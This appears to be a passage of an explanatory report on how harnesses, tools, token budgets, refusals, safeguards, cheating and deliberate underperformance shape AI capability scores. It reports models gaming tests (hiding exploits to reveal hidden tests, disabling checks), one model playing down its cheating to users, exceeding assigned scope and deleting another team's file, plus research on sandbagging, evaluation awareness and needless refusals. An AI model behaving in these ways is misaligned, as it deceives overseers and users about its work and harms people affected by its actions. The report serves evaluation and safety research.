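Neither Qwen's nor MiniMax's developer made any of the harnesses in Vats and Golev's experiment. Companies often tune their harnesses to their own models, and *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether this gives them an advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent software and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Both also ran in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from many companies. The test used 80 tasks, with two runs of each. Sixty-one tasks came from private company code repositories, and 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' stated training cut-offs.

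| Model and tasks | Maker's harness | Neutral harness | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 (−5.7 to +9.0) |
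| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The experiment found no clear average advantage for either kind of harness. Its intervals include differences of several points in either direction, so it does not show that the harnesses are equivalent.

For Opus, the small average combines two large effects that point in opposite directions:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2

If both effects are real, a customer whose work was half contest-style problems would find Anthropic's harness ahead by about 7 points, even though it is slightly behind on the test's average. When Arjmandi shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels at random, a contrast this large appeared only about 3 times in 1,000. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and could have divided the tasks in several other ways. The result justifies a new experiment with the split fixed in advance, but with 19 contest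 tasks it is weak evidence about other people's work.

The task pool was also unusual. Arjmandi first ran 256 tasks and kept all 24 on which Opus and GPT-5.5, each in its maker's harness, got different results. Those 24 were 9% of the original tasks but 30% of the final 80.

The scoring of timed-out runs affected the results more than the choice of harness did on average. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code the agent had written. With Opus, the neutral harness reached that limit in 32 of 160 runs and Anthropic's in only one. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a working solution. If Arjmandi had counted every timed-out run as a failure, as an early plan for the study specified, the neutral harness would have scored 43% and Anthropic's 49%.

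Two runs of a model in the same harness also produce somewhat different results. Liu and Han compared this variation with the effect of changing the harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating a run in the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

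For some models, scores did differ noticeably between harnesses. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because 34 of its runs ended when a reply hit the length limit, and 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. A tester therefore cannot use a harness effect measured on one model to correct another model's score.

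*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result. Across 642 coding tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

The best-known exception comes from CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published scientific results from the original code. The benchmark's organisers first ran Claude Opus 4.5 in their own harness, CORE-Agent, where it scored 42% at a cost of $169, according to their leaderboard page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. In Claude Code, the same model scored 78% for $87, according to the page for *Claude Code*. It was therefore clear within days that the first score was far below the model's limit. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted the new result, and the organisers spent three days checking it, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Correcting a few grading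 errors by hand widened the gap further, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

Claude Code does not always have this effect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured the time horizons of the same Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and of GPT-5 in Codex. Neither product outperformed METR's default harnesses, which are the simple ReAct loop and Triframe, a harness that consults an advisor subagent before every action. Claude Code therefore raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points over CORE-Agent but apparently gave it no advantage over METR's harnesses. This somewhat supports METR's later decision to run Sol in ReAct, although the result concerns older models and OpenAI now asks testers to include a Codex baseline.

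### Switching tools on and off

Removing tools can change a score far more than swapping harnesses. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) tested models on writing proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. When GPT-5.6 Sol received each of 230 problems in a single request, with no tools and no chance to revise, it solved 2.6% of them. With tools and the usual loop, it solved 70.9%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 1.3% to 64.3%.

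That comparison removes both the loop and the tools. Arnal and colleagues separated their effects by keeping the loop and removing individual tools on a fixed set of 72 problems, with a budget of up to $200 per problem. The checker runs a fragment of a proof, while the build compiles the whole project. Both show the model whether its work is correct.

| Tools available | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
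|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| No checker | 36 | 45 |
| No library search | 35 | 44 |
| No build | 24 | 39 |
| No checker and no build | 1 | 4 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Removing the checker alone made almost no difference, because the models could use the build instead. Without either, they could not check whether a proof worked, and they solved almost nothing. Testing only the removal of the checker would have wrongly suggested that feedback from Lean hardly matters.

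The same substitution explains a result from Liu and Han, who removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest problems. A model with a command line can edit files through it, so a tester may have given the model everything it needs even if the test's tools look different from the product's.

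Extra tools can also lower a score. In *TopoBench* (2026), a model solved 40% of 50 hard logic puzzles without tools. With tools for making moves and displaying the board, it solved 26%, because it kept making moves and taking them back while the history filled up. It solved 42% after the researchers added a tool that summarised the puzzle's state in numbers, and 50% with a fuller set of such tools. With only 50 puzzles, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

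Web access can change what a test measures. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the internet, and in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access. A customer with a known bug might want an agent that finds the published fix, but a score earned that way is weak evidence of how well the agent would repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

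### Compaction and budget on long tasks

A harness seldom needs compaction on short tasks, but on long ones compaction can determine how far a model gets. For example, it improved GPT-5.5's results on OpenAI's simulated networks.

The arithmetic of the loop shows why compaction and budget work together. The harness sends the history again at every step, and budgets like AISI's count those repeated tokens. If each step adds *d* tokens to the history, then after *n* steps the harness has sent a total of about

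*T* ≈ *d* × *n*² / 2

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the whole context counts against the budget at every step, and the context window holds 200,000 tokens. A budget of 10 million tokens then lasts about 141 steps. After 200 steps, the run has used 20 million tokens and the window is full. Without compaction the run ends there, so raising the budget from 20 million to 100 million would change nothing. With compaction the run can continue, and because no step can use more than 200,000 tokens, the remaining 80 million allow at least 400 more steps.

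AISI's largest gains come from tasks of this length. Its 32-step network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI gives 59% as the largest gain on AISI's networks from a tenfold larger budget. If this is a relative gain, a model that completed 10 steps would complete about 16 with the larger budget.

Whether a model finishes the attack depends even more sharply on the token budget. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early 2026 model from Anthropic completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens per attempt, and that its performance was still improving at that limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completed attacks.

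Larger budgets also help on narrower hacking tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular ran such tasks for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so ordinary customers and criminals could afford this budget.

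A token cap especially distorts time horizons, because longer tasks need more tokens and are cut off first. For current leading models on its narrow hacking tasks, AISI estimated that the horizon for 80% success, instead of the usual 50%, was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI accepts that the 2.5-million cap and a simple harness understate what models can do, but it still uses them for some of its tracking because, without the cap, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

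Outside hacking, the gains from larger budgets vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget and how much the gain varied across models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
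| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. Performance on HealthBench barely improved, even though its starting budget was tiny.

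### Why the effects differ in size

The effect of changing the harness depends largely on what the poorer set-up lacks. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all let a model read files, change them and run tests, so switching between them removes little that a coding task requires. In the AutoformBench experiment, the poorer set-up had no means of checking a proof. A bad connection between harness and benchmark can have a similar effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

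Task length also matters. Vats and Golev stopped every run after 15 minutes and Arjmandi after 20, which left little time for a run's history to exceed the context window or for a large budget to improve the result. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, mini-SWE-agent lost 11 of 45 runs with one model to a full context window, but most of those runs were on tasks that the other harnesses failed too. Arjmandi describes another study in which shortening old tool results roughly doubled a model's score when the context window was small and had almost no effect when it was large. The small average effects in the harness papers are therefore good evidence about coding jobs of moderate length, but poor evidence about a 20-hour attack on a network.

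A larger budget helps most when the model can tell whether it is making progress. A model can see whether an exploit gives access or a program passes its tests, but it gets no such signal when giving medical advice. AISI thinks this explains much of the pattern, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat result on HealthBench might also come from their harness or from the way another model graded the answers.

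The effect of changing the budget or harness also depends on the model. In AISI's tests, older models stopped improving at budgets where newer ones kept improving. Training can make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published gains from tools, prompting, scaffolding and similar techniques, and converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The review included no new experiments, and it measured gains over the bare models of its time. Current products already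 include tools and a harness, so a tester cannot expect equally large gains from adding them.

### Repeated attempts

A budget can also pay for several attempts instead of one long one. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* runs = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

average number of runs per success = 1 / *p*

With *p* = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A success takes 3.3 runs on average, so at $10 per run, each success costs about $33. A reported success rate of 30% can therefore mean near-certain success for an attacker who can try ten times.

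The estimate of *p* is often rough. Three successes in ten attempts, as in AISI's test of Mythos Preview, give a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. At the low end, ten more runs would produce at least one success only half the time, and each success would take 15 runs on average. At the high end, ten more runs would almost certainly produce at least one success, and each would take about 1.5 runs on average.

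The formula also applies to one task at a time, and it gives wrong results for a success rate averaged over many tasks. On the 72 Lean problems, Sol solved about 60% in each run. If it had had a 60% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 67 of them at least once in three runs. It solved only 45, because it solved nearly the same problems every time. Repeating a test helps when the outcome depends on chance, but does little when the model cannot do the task.

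When the total budget is fixed, making more attempts also means making each one shorter. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. With the ten short runs, the success rate on FrontierMath rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse. The rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench.

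Customers can benefit from ten attempts only if they can tell which one is right. An attacker can see whether an exploit has worked, but a patient with ten different answers has no way to check them. The same problem arises when a model can resubmit answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25 points when models got feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without feedback. The 9-point gain also depends on counting each model's best answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a second model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

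## Refusals, safeguards, cheating and deliberate underperformance

The experiments with harnesses and budgets rested on the assumptions that the model was trying to do the task and that its score showed whether it had succeeded. Either assumption can be wrong. A model may refuse, have its answer blocked by a filter, pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, or fail on purpose. Transcripts usually reveal refusals and blocked answers, and often reveal cheating, so testers can count the affected runs and adjust the score. Deliberate failure is harder to detect because it can look exactly like an inability to do the task.

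### Refusals and helpful-only versions

Automatic scoring normally counts a refusal as a wrong answer, even if the model knows the right one. OpenAI has this problem with a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as wrong, and 83.8% when they counted as right. OpenAI's threshold on this test is 80%, so whether the model is above or below it depends only on the scoring rule.

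The gap between the two scores implies that GPT-5.4 declined to answer about 18.8% of the questions in full. If it would have done as well on those as on the rest, its score would have been

65 / (100 − 18.8) ≈ 80%

which is almost exactly the threshold. That assumption may well be wrong, since the questions a model refuses could be harder than average.

OpenAI also reports the higher figure, which counts refusals as successes, to avoid underestimating a model. This is sensible for ruling out a danger but poor for ranking models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the cheaper Terra scored highest on this measure, at 84.1%, ahead of Sol, but that may be because it refused more often.

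A helpful-only version lets the tester get answers to the refused questions instead of guessing. But its weights differ from the product's, and the training that removes refusals could also change other abilities. SecureBio ran both kinds of Sol, and OpenAI reports the result from the strongest configuration on each benchmark, which is a reasonable precaution when the aim is to find the most the model can do.

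### Tests without the production safeguards

Several tests in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 examined one part of the protection and left out the rest.

| Test | What it left out | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts for disallowed content | System-level safeguards | The model's own replies |
| Jailbreaks over several turns | The full set of production safeguards, such as classifiers | The model's own resistance |
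| SecureBio's biology tests | Biological content filters and, for the railfree version, refusals | Help available to someone who gets past those protections |
| Refusal of biology requests | The monitor that scans conversations | The model's own replies |
| Monitor tests on high-risk examples | The model's own refusals | How much risky content the monitor flags |

A filter can remove a model's harmful answers but not add any, so the rate of harmful replies in the first two tests is an upper limit for the standard product, provided the prompts and instructions are the same. The rate does not show how often customers see such replies. OpenAI built the disallowed-content test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

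How far below that limit the product falls depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. In the most severe category of biology requests, 5.7% of Sol's own replies were unsafe. The monitor missed 5.2% of the risky biology examples in its test. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the share of severe requests that got past both would be

0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.3%

If the same requests defeated both layers, the share could be as high as 5.2%. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely. The two tests used different examples, so neither figure is a forecast. An attacker would also look for requests on which both layers fail. The monitor was weaker in cybersecurity, where it missed 19.4%.

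OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cybersecurity safeguards also interfere with some harmless requests, and it lets ChatGPT and Codex users retry a prompt on a less capable model. A programmer whose legitimate request triggers a filter may therefore get an answer from a model that Sol's benchmark scores don't describe. Needless refusals by the model itself have become less common. Sol avoided them on 98.9% of harmless biology requests, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

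OpenAI also left out safeguards in a later test of whether a model would exceed its assigned scope when given hard or impossible hacking tasks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without production safeguards. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, a later model that OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity, was 0.0%. Sol's result shows a strong tendency to exceed its scope on such tasks. It doesn't show how often the product's monitoring would have stopped the action, or how often ordinary work creates similar situations.

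### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, its suite of software tasks, with access to both the final checkpoint and a railfree version. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. Sol sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, such as ones meant to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

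To see why this matters so much, it helps to know how METR calculates a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it runs each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to the time a human expert needs. A curve of this kind can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *k* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half.

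Suppose a model makes six attempts at a 20-hour task. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the cheating runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. Judging from this task alone, the horizon would be below, at or above 20 hours, respectively. METR faced the same choice across its whole suite.

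| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR endorsed none of these figures because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Scoring cheating as failure may also underrate a model that could have done the work but found a quicker route, while scoring it as success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test.

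Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them could also bias the result, because if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will make it look better than it is.

The suite was too easy to measure the two higher figures reliably in any case. METR had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the interval around even the lowest estimate extends well past that point. METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks allow the suite to measure longer time horizons, but they don't by themselves prevent cheating.

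Cheating had distorted an earlier METR result without making it unusable. OpenAI recounts that GPT-5.4's successes at first suggested a horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of those successes came from cheating. METR, whose policy is to publish estimates it can stand behind, published a horizon for GPT-5.4 in April 2026. How cheating was scored changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of about two and Sol's by more than 20.

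Both corrections depend on detecting the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review those runs. Any cheating they miss stays in the data as a success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. Reviewers who read only a model's final answer would miss more. In AISI's tests, Sol often played down or left out its cheating when it summarised its work for the user, even though it called the same strategies cheating in its private reasoning.

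### How often models cheat

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. Under their definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing something wrong. NIST explains that the evaluator's intent matters for measurement because an unintended solution is poor evidence about performance outside the test.

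CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of the answer, and in grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task properly. The rates below are the share of transcripts in which cheating produced a successful solution:

- On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs in 0.3%.
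- On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% and disabled checks to pass the tests in 0.2%.
- On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, they crashed the target server in 4.8% when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw.

These figures are lower bounds. Most are too small to change a typical score by much, but the last could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. NIST also points out that cheating makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions. It cites tests by Scale AI in which models' performance fell by about 15% after testers blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

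Later tests produced much higher rates, partly because AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked. In hacking tests, it found attempts in 12% of Sol's samples and 15% of GPT-5.5's. During one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

The security company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios it had built to catch cheating, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

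METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact task instructions influence how often models cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, presented as tentative, that added one line to a task telling the model it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If this result holds up, telling newer models that they are being tested could make them look more honest than customers will find them.

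Customers can run into cheating in their own work. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was still using. An automatic check of free space would have counted that as a success. Cheating therefore inflates a capability score, and it is also evidence of a tendency that the deployed system may share. Testers who remove cheating runs to correct the score should still report them.

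### Models with a hidden skill

Researchers study deliberate underperformance by creating it, usually through *password-locking*, which means training a model to do a task poorly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to confirm that the model can still do the task well.

Greenblatt and colleagues established this approach in 2024. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) recounts their finding that fine-tuning on demonstrations could restore the locked skill. Also in 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could lower their performance to match a weaker system's.

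*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used the method in a contest between two teams. A red team prepared five versions of a language model, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had 160 hours of work to find the underperformers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

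The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless ones too. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, since the higher score is the relevant one whether the model was underperforming deliberately or just needed more training.

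The training example had to come from the test itself. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work. So a tester who cannot produce even one correct answer to a dangerous task cannot use the method.

Newer experiments suggest that fine-tuning is less dependable than it appeared in the contest. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods of recovering a locked skill in two Mistral models, a base version and one that follows instructions. Each is locked either with a password or by *circuit breaking*, which pushes the model's internal representations away from their original values. The table gives the percentage accuracy after each recovery attempt.

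| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit breaking, base | Circuit breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Putting five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
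| The paper's new method, using attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt worked far better than fine-tuning. In the contest, fine-tuning worked better and prompting was unreliable. The experiments used different models and training procedures, and the fine-tuning results here also varied widely between repeated trials, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. No method worked best on all four models. A tester who doesn't know what kind of lock to expect would do better to try several methods and keep the highest score.

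Two other recent experiments changed a model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) treats the locked and unlocked states as two positions along one direction in that activity. In a small Qwen model, moving the activity from the locked position (−28) to the unlocked one (+68) recovered 90% to 101% of the hidden skill on new questions, while a random change recovered none. Across eleven password-locked models, the method did as well as fine-tuning. In models released by another team, it recovered at least 94% of the lost performance in two Mistral models but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B.

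*A Causal Model* obtained similar recoveries for four kinds of lock in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but only where its theory predicted them. If a model had begun to underperform on its own, a tester would have to find the unlocked position without a password to confirm it.

### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

A model awaiting release has no known password, so Apollo tested GPT-5.5 by giving it a motive to underperform. The model had information that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. It still scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on a separate task, which leaves almost no room for deliberate underperformance on those questions.

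Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of these samples, which makes the result less reassuring. The model may have answered correctly because it recognised a test for sandbagging. If so, the result is little evidence of how it would behave on a biology test that gave no hint of checking for sandbagging.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still misjudge what the test is for. In one of Apollo's later sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Such mistakes make it harder for a model to underperform in a way that serves its aims. The model could still behave differently under test than in deployment, and OpenAI saw very little reasoning about tests or grading when it simulated Sol's use on real traffic.

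### Correcting a score after the test

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 tasks, with production safeguards off. The model solves 50 honestly, cheats on 10, refuses 15 and fails the other 25. From the transcripts alone, the tester can calculate three scores. The score is 50% if cheating and refusals count as failures, 75% if they count as successes, and 67% if the tester leaves out the 25 tasks the model cheated on or refused.

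The tester has to rerun some tasks to replace this range with one figure. A helpful-only version of the model can attempt the 15 tasks that the original refused, and the original can repeat the other 10 once the tester has closed the loopholes. If the helpful-only version solves 9 of its 15 tasks and the original solves 4 of its 10, the corrected score is 63%.

The 25 failures are harder to deal with. Some transcripts may show a missing file or an exhausted budget, and the tester can repair those runs. But if the model failed 20 of the tasks on purpose, its real score would be 83%, and the tester might see no sign of this in the transcripts. To find out, the tester would need to try further elicitation, such as training the model on correct answers or changing its internal activity. An outside tester with only API access, as METR had with Sol, usually cannot change the model's internal activity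 and may not be able to train it either.

To get a score for the product with its safeguards on, the tester has to rerun the tasks through the product, once as an ordinary customer would and once with someone trying to get past the safeguards. That score can't be calculated from the 63%.

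## The same model tested at different stages

Outside testers often receive a checkpoint before training ends, so the weights change again before release. Testing two checkpoints under the same conditions shows what the training between them changed. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, largely because of its hacking skills. It instead gave selected organisations access for defensive security work under its Project Glasswing programme.

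### AISI's two rounds of tests

AISI tested Mythos Preview on two of its simulated networks, or cyber ranges. One was "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate attack. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. On both ranges the agent starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders.

The first results came out in April. AISI then received a newer checkpoint and published its results in May, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

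| Range | First checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The newer Mythos checkpoint completed the attack on The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the older one in three of ten. With so few attempts, this difference alone could easily be chance. If the nine successes were divided at random between two groups of ten attempts, one group would have three or fewer about 37% of the time (the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in the older checkpoint's favour to 60 in the newer one's. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts per checkpoint to reliably detect a true change from 30% to 60%.

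The Cooling Tower results add some evidence of improvement. Assuming the first checkpoint also had ten attempts there, the p-value for that range alone is about 0.21. An exact test that combines the two ranges gives about 0.07, which makes a real improvement likely but not certain. The average number of steps completed would be more informative, because failed attempts also count towards it. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. On Cooling Tower, AISI found that the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

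AISI's shorter hacking tasks are little help in comparing the checkpoints. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so no checkpoint could score higher on them.

Both rounds allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI doesn't describe the harness it used on the ranges in either post, so a better harness could account for part of the gain. AISI attributes the gain to the newer checkpoint and concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

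### Which version the partners received

AISI did not say which of its two checkpoints matched the one in Project Glasswing. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, places AISI's newer results with the "April" version, which partners received on 7 April. It describes that version as much stronger than the "early" version, which came from an internal checkpoint.

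Anthropic's documents fit this account. Its 7 April system card describes outside hacking tests on "an early snapshot", which completed a simulated corporate attack but failed on an operational-technology range. The card does not name the tester, but the results match AISI's first round. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cited the completion of both ranges as evidence about the model that Anthropic's roughly 50 partners were using. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably the partners' version, or very close to it. Only Epoch AI explicitly states that they match.

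If so, the range results available at launch understated the capabilities of the model that partners had just received. Writing about the May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) said that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities a month after launch. According to Epoch AI, however, the partners' model had been that capable all along, and AISI had only just tested it.

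### The comparison with GPT-5.5

The mix-up between versions also affected a public argument. Some people noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which the partners did not have. That version did perform very close to GPT-5.5. On The Last Ones, for example, both completed 3 of 10 attempts.

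Epoch AI gives a second reason for the confusion. On many of the benchmarks, the best models were already close to the highest possible score, so even the April version could not score much higher than GPT-5.5.

For a clearer comparison, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. The April version scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months, so the two intervals overlap. The index is also a weak measure of what training added between the two Mythos versions, because the two versions' scores come partly from different benchmarks. For instance, the result on a test of detecting attacks comes from the early version, while the ExploitBench result comes from the April version.

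Mythos Preview has a large lead on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it achieved full code execution on 21 of 41 flaws, while no other model in the same harness did so on any. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts.

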